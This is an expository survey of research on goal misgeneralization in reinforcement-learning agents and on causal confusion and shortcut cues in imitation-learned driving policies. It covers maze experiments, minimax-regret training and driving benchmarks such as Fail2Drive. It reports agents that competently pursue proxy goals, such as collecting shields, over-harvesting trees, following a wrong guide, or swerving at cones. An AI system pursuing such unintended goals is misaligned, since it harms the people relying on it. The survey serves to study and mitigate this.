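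Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the software shrinks each image before the network receives it, which made the lines vanish about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The original choice between them therefore wasn't quite fair. They built a simpler five-by-five maze with no dead ends, where both objects were always visible and had pure colors. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

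The researchers then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents preferred the gem to a red line, though several equally competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line.

The researchers attribute this apparent interest in shape to how computers store color. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green, so a network can learn to find a yellow line using the green channel alone. Such a network would respond to a green line much as it does to a yellow one, and would have difficulty detecting a red line. If this is right, an agent that prefers a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for about 56 percent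 of the variation in the second, which leaves much of it unexplained. One agent contradicted the prediction by preferring the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem.

Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

These results confirm that agents competently go to the wrong object. A trained agent in the simplified maze reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. But "yellow things" was a poor description of what the agent pursued, and the right description can change between training runs.

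### More than a hundred agents and their preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in such choices. They trained agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross, in eight-by-eight mazes. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had seen in training.

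Nothing in the training required these choices to make sense together. To see if they did, the researchers gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The researchers scored each object using the formula behind chess ratings. Under this formula, an agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds must prefer crosses to diamonds by an even larger margin. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object would win in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

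So the agents kept functioning in front of unfamiliar objects and chose among them consistently. However, a simple detector could produce the same stable ranking if it responded strongly to crosses, less to rings and weakly to diamonds, and the agent walked toward whatever activated it most.

Shape influenced these agents more than color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues reported. Brown and Young cite earlier work in which networks of this type favored shape. But the two studies used different mazes, objects and networks, and Brown and Young used one random seed per agent. Given the green-line result, treating either preference as a general rule would be rash.

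After training on a second object, the agents often still valued features of the first, even features that the second object lacked. Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and training raises both until the total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. When the agent then trains on a red ring, red already supplies 1, so training adds only 1 more, split equally between the two features. Red rises to 1.5 and ring to 0.5, while cross stays at 1. If this agent is then placed in a maze with a black cross and a black ring, the model predicts that it will choose the cross about 62 percent of the time, although its most recent training rewarded it for reaching rings.

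When the researchers added measured differences between features, the model predicted agents' choices better than the alternatives they tried. A version fitted only to agents trained on one object also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences.

### Shields, trees and a bad guide

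In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a definition that also requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal. This rules out an agent that does something else only because it can't do what its designers wanted. Three of their examples involve narrow agents.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent should collect apples and needs shields to protect itself from monsters. Training episodes were short, so shields mattered much more than apples. In longer episodes, the agent should eventually have switched to collecting apples, but it kept collecting shields.

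In Tree Gridworld, the agent keeps learning while it acts, so there are no separate training and test phases. It learned to chop trees as fast as possible and wiped them out, although the best policy was to chop sustainably. The trees eventually came back and the agent recovered. A follow-up post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, notes that the agent could not have recovered if the game were changed slightly so that extinct trees never returned, which means continual learning does not protect against irreversible mistakes.

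In the third case, Cultural Transmission, an agent in a simulated world has to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide.

One reader of the post objected that these look like capability failures. The environment suddenly changes and the agent has no way to adapt, "so of course it fails", while the tree-chopping agent, which could adapt, ended up doing what its designers wanted. The objection is partly right. An agent that has rarely played long enough to run out of monsters has had little chance to learn that shields then stop being useful, and we could call that missing knowledge. But the agent still acts competently, and we would expect to find this kind of missing knowledge in any case of goal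 misgeneralization. The CoinRun policy also lacked the experience that would have taught it about coins. The disagreement is partly over whether "capability" includes knowing which outcome matters or only being able to reach it.

These examples prove that narrow agents can pursue proxies, but they don't show what fraction of agents do. The post reports that Monster Gridworld took a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In other versions it moved around more or less at random. The researchers also tried many other ideas that never worked well enough to publish, and one experiment with a language model produced weird behavior rather than competent pursuit of anything. Cultural Transmission didn't need this kind of adjustment. Another reader concluded that agents don't stay this competent in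 strange circumstances by default. One of the researchers agreed that this was true of systems at the time, but expected it to change as systems became more capable.

### How rare can the exceptions be?

Two percent of levels were enough to correct the CoinRun policy, but a smaller share, such as 0.5 percent, might not be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this question mathematically and then in games. Let V(π; θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ under the true reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return there. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the true reward. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training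 levels and a larger share β of the levels used after training.

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return, but in practice it stops somewhat short of the best. Let ε be the shortfall it tolerates. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there exists a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- is ideal for the proxy after deployment, and
- then falls more than βC short of the best true return.

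The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

For example, suppose a policy that always goes to the corner misses the cheese in 0.5 percent of training levels, and each miss loses the whole return of 1. Its average loss is 0.005 × 1 = 0.005, which is within a training tolerance of 0.01. If 90 percent of the levels after deployment have the cheese elsewhere, the same policy loses 0.9 on average.

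This shows that training could settle on the proxy, not that it will, because a policy that goes to the cheese has zero loss and is also acceptable. The theorem does not account for which of the two is easier to learn, the factor that Langosco and colleagues thought would usually decide the outcome.

The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary, a program that chooses the levels. It looks for levels with high regret, meaning the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy actually gets:

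G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Training then looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest, where Λ is any mixture of levels that the adversary might choose:

minimize over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

In the example, the adversary would pick only from the 0.5 percent of levels where the cheese is not in the corner. The policy's regret on those levels is 1, a hundred times the tolerance, so the policy is no longer an acceptable result of training.

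The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum falls at most ε short of the best true return after deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. This is because regret after deployment can't exceed the worst-case regret. If a policy can see the whole level, it can in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of the optimum has at most ε. If the policy sees only part of the level, the bound also has to include any regret that no policy could avoid.

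An adversary that chooses training levels works better if it maximizes regret than if it minimizes scores, because it could minimize scores by walling off the cheese, which leaves every policy with zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against a score-minimizing adversary can still allow goal misgeneralization when even the best policy does badly in some levels.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate. If the adversary can't move the cheese out of the corner, a policy that heads for the corner has zero regret in every available level, so it counts as perfect during training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels, which designers may not have thought about carefully.

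### Adversaries in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small grid games. In the first, the cheese is usually in a corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, which is the proxy. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in nearly all distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and tested the policies only on distinguishing levels.

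Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and keys games until distinguishing levels made up around 10 percent of the mixture. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough to prevent it. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every task, and a designer can't know the safe share for a new task in advance.

They compared this with two kinds of adversary. Robust prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuses them. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels. In the corner game, every adversarial method they tried worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed.

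Results depended heavily on how the adversary estimated regret. A practical estimate compares the policy's current return with the highest return any attempt has achieved in that level. The researchers also used an exact estimate, computed by an algorithm that solves each maze. With the exact estimate, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive share they tested, even 0.001 percent. With the practical estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. High returns are hard to reach by luck in a level with only 3 chests, so the adversary underestimated regret in the levels that mattered and neglected them. The best results thus required the highest possible score for each level, which is available for a small maze but not for most tasks people want to automate.

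The researchers also tested an adversary that starts with no distinguishing levels. Replay can't help in this case because there are no such levels to replay, and ACCEL's standard edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL was able to prevent goal misgeneralization.

Policies shifted gradually from going to the corner to going to the cheese. The researchers tested 122 cheese positions in one maze layout, and policies trained with more distinguishing levels or a better adversary reached the cheese in a larger proportion of them. There is no single answer to whether such a policy "has the goal" of reaching the cheese, because it succeeds for some positions and fails for others.

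In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) try to correct the agent's behavior without using the true reward in the rare levels. They repeated the corner-maze experiment with regions of up to size 10 and, like Langosco and colleagues, found that agents learned to seek the cheese as the region grew. For their remedy, they paused training two thirds of the way through and gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's behavior. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. They then ran the agent in mazes with cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better of two attempts, and trained a new reward on those choices. Finally, they resumed training the agent on the original levels with the new reward.

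This improved performance for seven of the ten region sizes but made no difference when the cheese was always in the same place. The rest of the agent's training used levels where going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same thing, so even a reward that favors the cheese gives both policies the same total.

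## Why do driving policies that copy humans learn the wrong cue?

The game agents described above learned from a reward, but a policy that learns by imitation has only recordings of what an expert saw and did, and it can fail differently. Each recorded moment contains whatever made the expert act, along with everything else in view. If two features of the scene predict the action equally well, the training loss is the same whichever one the network uses.

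### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Engineers train two identical networks on the same recorded drives. One gets images of the windshield and dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the expert closely in training, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, which works on the recordings because the light and the braking go together. When the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so seeing a pedestrian in the road never makes the network start braking.

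The policy fails because it treats something correlated with the expert's action as the cause of that action, an error called causal confusion. Testing the network on recordings it hasn't seen doesn't expose the error, because the expert drove in those too and the correlation still holds. An experimenter could expose it by switching the light on by hand and observing that the expert doesn't brake.

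To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave imitators extra information about the previous action. In three Atari games, this was a small number in the corner of the screen. Imitators with this information needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the others did, but scored lower when they played.

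The researchers also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when the policies drove in the game, the one that received past positions covered about half the distance of the other (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

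De Haan and colleagues propose finding the causes by experiment. They describe each observation by n factors, each of which may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network to act under all of these hypotheses, blanking out the factors assumed not to be causes. They then run the network under different hypotheses and keep the factors associated with high scores. In Pong, they used 30 factors, which gave about a billion hypotheses, so they estimated each factor's contribution separately instead of trying every set. This restored performance to the level of an imitator trained without the printed number.

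Recordings are not enough for this method, though, because the policy must act in the environment and someone must score the results. The method also works less well when the factors are mixed together, as they are in raw camera images, and the researchers had tested it only in simplified settings.

### Repeating the last action

Even if engineers cover a dashboard light, a driving policy's other inputs can reveal the car's past actions. Policies often receive several recent camera frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Those frames also reveal whether the car itself was braking or accelerating. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the result the copycat problem, in which the imitator learns to repeat the expert's previous action. They expect it wherever the expert's actions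 rarely change and the inputs reveal the previous action.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, each labeled "brake" or "accelerate", and the expert's action changes in only 10 of them. A copycat policy that always repeats the last action is right in 990 frames, or 99 percent. Another policy responds to the road but brakes or releases the brake a little early or late, so it is right in only 970 frames, or 97 percent, and has a higher loss than the copycat. But once the copycat controls the car, it never brakes if it was already accelerating, and never moves off if it was stationary with the brake on. A recording 100 times as long, with the same proportion of changes, would still give the copycat 99 percent.

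Training does not have to end with the copycat policy, because a perfect policy would still have a lower loss. But the two policies differ on only ten frames, which supply very little of the training signal.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying of past actions in six simulated robot tasks by predicting each policy's next action from its previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in every task. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the error in predicting the imitator's actions was about an eighth of the error for the expert. Some policies trained to imitate a running robot never left their starting position.

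The remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal encoding, and trains the policy to make this difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would harm the policy, because the next action usually resembles the previous one. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action does not already provide. In a two-legged walking task, the average return rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert.

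In Hopper, a version of this remedy achieved more than twice the return of ordinary imitation, even though its error in predicting the expert's actions was about ten times as large. A policy that matches the expert more closely can therefore perform worse. The improvement was not yet significant with image inputs, which matter most for driving.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related failure in the CARLA driving simulator. Their policy received one camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so low speed predicts no throttle. The trained policies sometimes stopped, for instance at a red light, and then failed to start again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. It caused a larger share of failures as they added training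 data, and in most scenarios the best results came from 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100. They attribute this to routine driving accumulating in the data faster than variety.

The researchers reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that the policy would depend less on the speed it was given. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose only from 54 to 56 percent. Some cars still got stuck, and the researchers say the method is "not a final solution".

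### The car's own speed

A driving policy can also score well using the car's own motion, without any view of the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network on only the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and navigation command. On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, its planned path was on average 0.35 meters from the human's. UniAD and VAD, which also used cameras, averaged 0.46 and 0.37 meters when their planners received the car's motion. The human was driving straight in 73.9 percent of the data, so continuing the current motion was usually close to correct.

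To test whether VAD used its cameras, Li and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one. VAD could no longer detect objects, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. When they kept the original images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 meters. A planner should respond to speed, so the second result alone would be unremarkable, but together the results show that VAD's plans depended far more on how the car was already moving than on what was in front of it.

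The earlier scores missed some of the harm of planning without cameras. Li and colleagues added a measure of how often the planned path hits the edge of the road. This happened in 2.9 percent of cases for the network without cameras, compared with 1.6 percent for UniAD.

### Steering toward the next point on the route

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes a shortcut, reliance on target points, that was harder to recognize as a flaw because it improved closed-loop driving. Policies in CARLA usually receive these points, which mark the route and lie in the center of the lane, on average 30 meters apart. The policies completed most of their routes, even though imitators should drift as their steering errors accumulate. The researchers trained one version of a policy with target points and another with commands such as "turn right", which don't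 indicate where the lane is. The version with target points completed 84 percent of its route on average, compared with 56 percent for the version with commands.

When the researchers then forced cars out of their lanes, into positions unlike those in training, the planned paths still bent toward the nearest target point. The expert's path always passes through these points, so steering toward them fits the recordings. It also brings a drifting car back to the lane center. But when the next point lies beyond a bend, steering toward it makes the car cut the corner and enter the opposing lane.

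In one such case, a separate output of the network showed the road correctly, but the network still planned a path across it. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the network lost location information when it averaged its features over the whole scene. They replaced the averaging with a component that preserves location and added training images from shifted and rotated viewpoints. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometer, and the driving score rose from 39 to 49, although scores varied by 8 or 9 points between training runs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues note that some gains credited to better network designs come partly from this tendency to follow the route points.

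### What recent remedies achieve

More imitation doesn't reliably remove these failures. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests an adapted version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in simulations reconstructed from real drives. Training longer on recordings gave the lowest open-loop error among the related versions, but also the largest increase in drives that scored zero because of a failure that was the car's fault.

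In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) write that each form of causal confusion has so far needed either its own fix or the burdensome general remedy of asking an expert what to do in situations the policy has reached. They found no specific fix that researchers had shown to work on another form.

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the demonstrations. Human drivers drift within the lane for reasons the cameras don't record, and a network may learn to associate these movements with irrelevant features. The method replaces points on the human's path with nearby points on the lane center and penalizes plans that overlap the predicted positions of other road users. On Bench2Drive, the resulting policy did much better than the same network trained by pure imitation,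 with a closed-loop driving score of 78.08, but it successfully completed only 48.64 percent of routes. The method also trains the policy directly to follow lanes and avoid collisions, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned why humans do so.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, use a formula from causal inference. They worry, for example, that if other cars brake mostly at intersections, a policy will learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one. To estimate the effect of a feature s on the action Y, the formula averages over background conditions z in their usual proportions:

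P(Y | do(s)) = Σ P(Y | s, z) · P(z)

In the crossing example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 frames contain a pedestrian and the driver brakes in exactly those. The flashing beacon is on in 90 of them, and also in 10 frames with no pedestrian, because it sometimes sticks. The driver therefore brakes in 90 percent of frames with the beacon on and about 1 percent with it off. But the formula gives a braking probability of 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1 whether the beacon is on or off, so the beacon has no effect on braking.

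This calculation depends on the 20 frames in which either the beacon or the pedestrian appears without the other. If they always appeared together, there would be no data on what the driver does when the beacon flashes at an empty crossing, and applying the formula would require further assumptions. Tang and colleagues also don't know the background conditions in advance, so they approximate them by grouping the internal features of an already trained VAD network. Those groups may miss the condition that matters. Their main evaluation uses open-loop scores on nuScenes, where blanking the cameras had little effect on VAD.

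Another approach is to train the policy on the results of its own driving. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) put the policy in a simulator and reward it for staying close to the recorded human's position and speed. When surrounding cars could react, this method had a closed-loop score of 86.51, compared with 32.36 for ordinary imitation using the same small network. That gap overstates the method's advantage over imitation in general, because the best of the more elaborate imitation planners scored 83.31. Unlike ordinary imitation, the method also ends a drive with a penalty if the car collides with something or leaves the road.

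Still, one result suggests training in the simulator changed how the network used its inputs. Information about the car's own motion made open-loop imitators worse but improved the policy trained in the simulator. The researchers suggest acting in closed loop helps a policy learn how its motion and decisions are actually related. A policy that just repeats its previous action in the simulator soon falls behind or hits something, so copying is no longer associated with success.

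This fits a rival explanation, which Guo and colleagues mention, that the failures come from distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions rather than from causal confusion. The two explanations overlap, since de Haan and colleagues also hold that the wrong cue causes failures when the policy takes over. But their remedies differ, and practice in the situations a policy creates can help even if nobody identifies the cue. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, asking an expert about 1,000 such situations raised the return in the walking task to 2,170, compared with 1,296 for their own method.

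### Does a higher score show that the policy learned the cause?

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the images in a camera-based planner with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. These features could show the road layout and where traffic is usually heavy, but not where other cars were at that moment. The planner also received the car's speed and acceleration.

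The NAVSIM benchmark takes one moment from a real drive and simulates the planned path for four seconds. On this benchmark, the original planner scored 93.7, and the one driving from memory scored 91.1. With neither cameras nor memories, the planner scored 72.9. The planner with memories drove more cautiously, and its initial motion often revealed that the human had already begun to brake. Its score fell much further on Bench2Drive, where drives are longer and the starting motion reveals little.

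The experiment shows that a planner could ignore current traffic and still score almost as well as the original planner, but not that the original planner did so. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate where a driver intends to go from how the driver responds to other vehicles. Its system first plans a path as if the road were empty, then learns adjustments for the surrounding traffic. The system scored 91.2 on the same version of NAVSIM, only 0.1 more than the planner that couldn't see traffic, so its score isn't evidence that it learned the right causes, though it may well have.

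Closed-loop scores are better evidence because they reveal policies that just repeat their previous action and cars that never start moving. A policy can still score well by using a shortcut that works on the test routes, as some did by steering toward target points. Testers therefore also need to vary the cues separately, for example by editing one element of a scene.

### Is a shortcut a goal?

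A policy that learns one of these shortcuts responds to a cue without acting to bring about any particular outcome. If low speed is the cue that keeps the car with the inertia problem from accelerating, pushing it up to normal speed should make it drive on. A car with the goal of staying still should brake instead. Similarly, a copycat that reaches a hill repeats the same throttle and slows down, whereas a policy with the goal of keeping its speed would increase the throttle.

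Steering toward route points is a harder case. A car pushed out of its lane heads for the same point from different positions, using different movements. This resembles the pursuit of a goal, but the single rule "aim at the point" also explains it, just as the switch explains the thermostat's behavior. As with the green door, a route that first leads away from the target would show which explanation is right. The cars that cut corners and entered the opposing lane behaved as if they were following the rule.

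## What do driving policies do when the scene breaks the training pattern?

PlanT 2.0 is easy to test with edited scenes because its input is a list of objects. An experimenter can move a traffic cone by changing a few numbers in the list, then compare the paths planned before and after the edit. PlanT 2.0 also drives well on familiar routes, so general incompetence can't explain what it does after an edit. Its driving score on Bench2Drive was 92.4, fairly close to the 97.0 of the rule-based expert it imitates.

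### Moving the cones

In CARLA's standard construction scenario, a warning sign and cones block the car's lane, and the car has to go around them. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the construction site into the opposite lane in one test and to the side of the road in another. The planner PlanT 2.0 swerved both times, although nothing was in its way. When they left the site in the car's lane but deleted the cones, the planner drove straight at the warning sign.

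The planner had learned a shortcut, which was to swerve when it detected cones. A policy that aimed to stay on clear road would have done the opposite in all three tests. The researchers attribute the shortcut to the small variety of obstacles in CARLA, which lets a network do well without learning whether an object is in its path.

The expert's fixed paths leave the planner unable to steepen a lane change. They also pass so close to obstacles that a small error in imitating them leads to a collision. The planner sometimes scrapes an obstacle, usually by returning to its lane too early. These capability failures don't show what the planner would pursue if it could steer better.

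The expert's timing is also too predictable. It pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, and the training data contain only successful drives. In the data, a car at an angle to its lane therefore nearly always has a clear road ahead. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle with traffic approaching and rotated it by hand. In all four scenarios they tried, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was rotated about 10 to 15 degrees, despite the oncoming cars.

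When the researchers rotated a car that hadn't begun to overtake, its angle alone was enough to make the planner accelerate. Someone who watched only complete drives might instead explain such acceleration as a goal of finishing an overtake once it has begun.

A shortcut can also put the planner in a situation it can't handle. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out at a moment set by the approaching car's speed. PlanT 2.0 brakes in response to the arrangement of parked cars, before any of them moves. Braking early delays the trigger, so the planner gets closer to the parked car than it did in training. At distances below six meters, it plans to drive at 36 kilometers per hour and hits the car as it pulls out.

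These edits tested one planner with perfect knowledge of nearby objects, in one simulator. The researchers expect CARLA policies that use cameras to have similar flaws, because most of the flaws come from the shared training data and expert. Their later benchmark, Fail2Drive, let them test this.

### One hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive adds 17 new classes of scenario to CARLA and tests policies in closed loop on 100 pairs of routes, each with a familiar route and a changed one. The routes average 219 meters long. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models and found that the success rate was, on average, 22.8 percent lower on the changed routes.

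This is a relative change, as the formula in *BLUE* (2026) makes clear:

change = 100 × (M_new − M_familiar) / M_familiar

SimLingo succeeded on 79.3 percent of familiar routes and 55.0 percent of changed ones, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6 percent of its success rate on familiar routes. Across the seven models, the average drop was about 15 percentage points.

The average hides large differences between kinds of change. For the four models that drove reliably on familiar routes, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate changed as follows:

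| What is new | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| An object that calls for no reaction | Construction site in the opposite lane | about −4% |
| An unfamiliar reason to slow down or stop | An animal crossing the road | −7.2% |
| An unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | A parked car at an odd angle | −33.6% |
| A situation that calls for new behavior | A completely blocked road | −53.6% |

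On the blocked road, trucks, vans or hay bales cover every lane, and the car must wait 60 seconds until they disappear. The training scenarios contained only obstacles that a car could get past. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 percent of its score, although it received the exact position of every object. TransFuser++, which combines a camera with lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), lost only 26.7 percent but still failed to stop reliably. In one case it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to drive at full speed anyway, which shows that its plan did not depend on the detection in the right way.

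In the more extreme painted-wall test, a large wall stands across the road, and in four of five cases it has a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo adapted its path to the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. The photograph can't fully explain the failures, because PlanT 2.0 does not receive images and lidar would register a flat surface. When SimLingo did react to a wall, it tried to change lanes, as it would for a familiar obstacle, and crashed.

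The researchers also ran a rule-based expert that reads true positions from the simulator. Its success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 percent, so a car can complete nearly all the changed routes safely. This result doesn't show that hand-written rules generalize better than learned policies, because the researchers had extended the expert to handle the new scenarios.

Several models transferred some behavior. They often braked for deer and zebras, whose upright bodies and long legs resemble those of pedestrians, but more often ignored or misidentified pigs and crocodiles. Snow or stickers on stop signs made no difference to three of the four models. SimLingo's rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 percent, but the model still recognized the signs and only stopped too far from the line, a distinction the violation rate alone would not show.

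### When the right response is to do nothing

If a policy swerves whenever there are cones ahead, testers who only put cones in its lane will conclude that it avoids obstacles. Fail2Drive therefore includes scenes where the car should keep driving, such as a crowd standing on the sidewalk or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

PlanT 2.0 swerved for construction that was outside its lane. It also made a wide detour around a single mailbox that stood on the centerline, where CARLA usually puts cones, but did not block its way. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lanes for construction beside the road, but then usually drove on. Both models drove about 10 percent slower in these scenes.

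Most models did well when the test required ignoring an object, but a policy that never notices the object would also pass, so the result is informative only alongside scenes where the object matters. PlanT 2.0 avoided a mailbox that was not in its way, yet its score fell from 100 to zero when testers removed the cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign in the road. These results are strong evidence that it reacts to a familiar arrangement of objects rather than to a blocked path. TransFuser++ relied instead on the main warning sign in the construction scene, and its score fell from 33 to zero when testers removed it.

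More recent systems do better. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trains a policy on moments from its own driving shortly before an expert had to take over. The policy's success rate on the changed routes was about 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's, and it slowed and stopped at the fully blocked road, which its training didn't include. Its developers suspect that it learned a general response to a blocked path. If so, that is a step toward the intended outcome, but they haven't tested this by varying what blocks the road. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a driving model with an added runtime system succeeded on 94 percent of the changed routes. That score is for the combined system, so it doesn't show that the network itself learned to respond differently.

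All these results come from a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) also warns that the driving score can misrank an agent that forces its way past. In the PlanT 2.0 experiments, a car that kept accelerating after a crash could free itself and improve its overall score despite the penalties.

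### Removing a pedestrian from a real image

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs from real drives. They either erased a pedestrian near the car's path and filled in the background, or kept the pedestrian and made the image look as if it had been taken at night. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5 percent of the erased versions, and in 89.9 percent of the night-style versions.

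The researchers gave these images to six driving policies and compared the paths they planned for the next 2.5 seconds. The distance between two plans X and Y is an average over T sampled moments:

D(X, Y) = (1/T) Σ ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖

They calculated two displacements from it:

F = D(X_original, X_removed)

I = D(X_original, X_night)

F measures how far the plan moves when the pedestrian is removed. If the removal puts the car 0, 1 and 2 meters further ahead at three sampled moments, F is 1 meter. I measures how far the plan moves when the lighting changes in a way that shouldn't affect it. A policy that responds to people and ignores lighting has a large F and a small I. On average, all six policies had a smaller F than I. On one set of images, removing the pedestrian moved their plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as changing the lighting did, and three policies planned to drive faster in the dark.

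The researchers counted a response as avoidance only if F was at least half a meter and the average clearance from the pedestrian grew by at least half a meter. They checked clearance because a large F could come from a plan that moved toward the pedestrian. Where they had a night-style plan for comparison, F also had to exceed I.

In most of the 246 scenes, the recorded car was standing still, so a plan that didn't change was usually correct. To create more cases that called for a reaction, the researchers also told the policies that the car was moving at 4 or 8 meters per second. Including the recorded speed, they tested six policies at three speeds, for a total of 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a meter of where the pedestrian actually went. The policies showed avoidance in 15 of those cases, or 1.9 percent.

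This threshold is easy to meet. Braking at 0.5 meters per second squared, much gentler than an ordinary stop, would move the plan by about half a meter on average over 2.5 seconds. For every policy, the median change in clearance was at most 3 centimeters.

The test was open-loop, however, and a policy controlling a car might still brake a moment later, once the pedestrian takes another step. On a scale from −1 to 1, seeing the pedestrian improved the policies' safety by 0.00 to 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the recorded human drivers. But the humans had an advantage because they could keep adjusting as the pedestrian moved.

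The artificial speeds are another weakness. A policy may receive images from a parked car along with a speed reading of 8 meters per second, a combination that never occurs in real driving. This is a particular problem for AutoVLA, which reads four successive frames from each camera. At the recorded speeds, where this conflict does not arise, avoidance occurred in one of the 53 cases that called for it. The rate is the same, but one case is too few to establish it.

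SimLingo's results need the most caution because it trained only in the CARLA simulator. Its plans moved toward the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13, which is probably a capability failure caused by the move from simulated to real images. The main finding does not depend on SimLingo, since the median plan of every other policy also barely changed.

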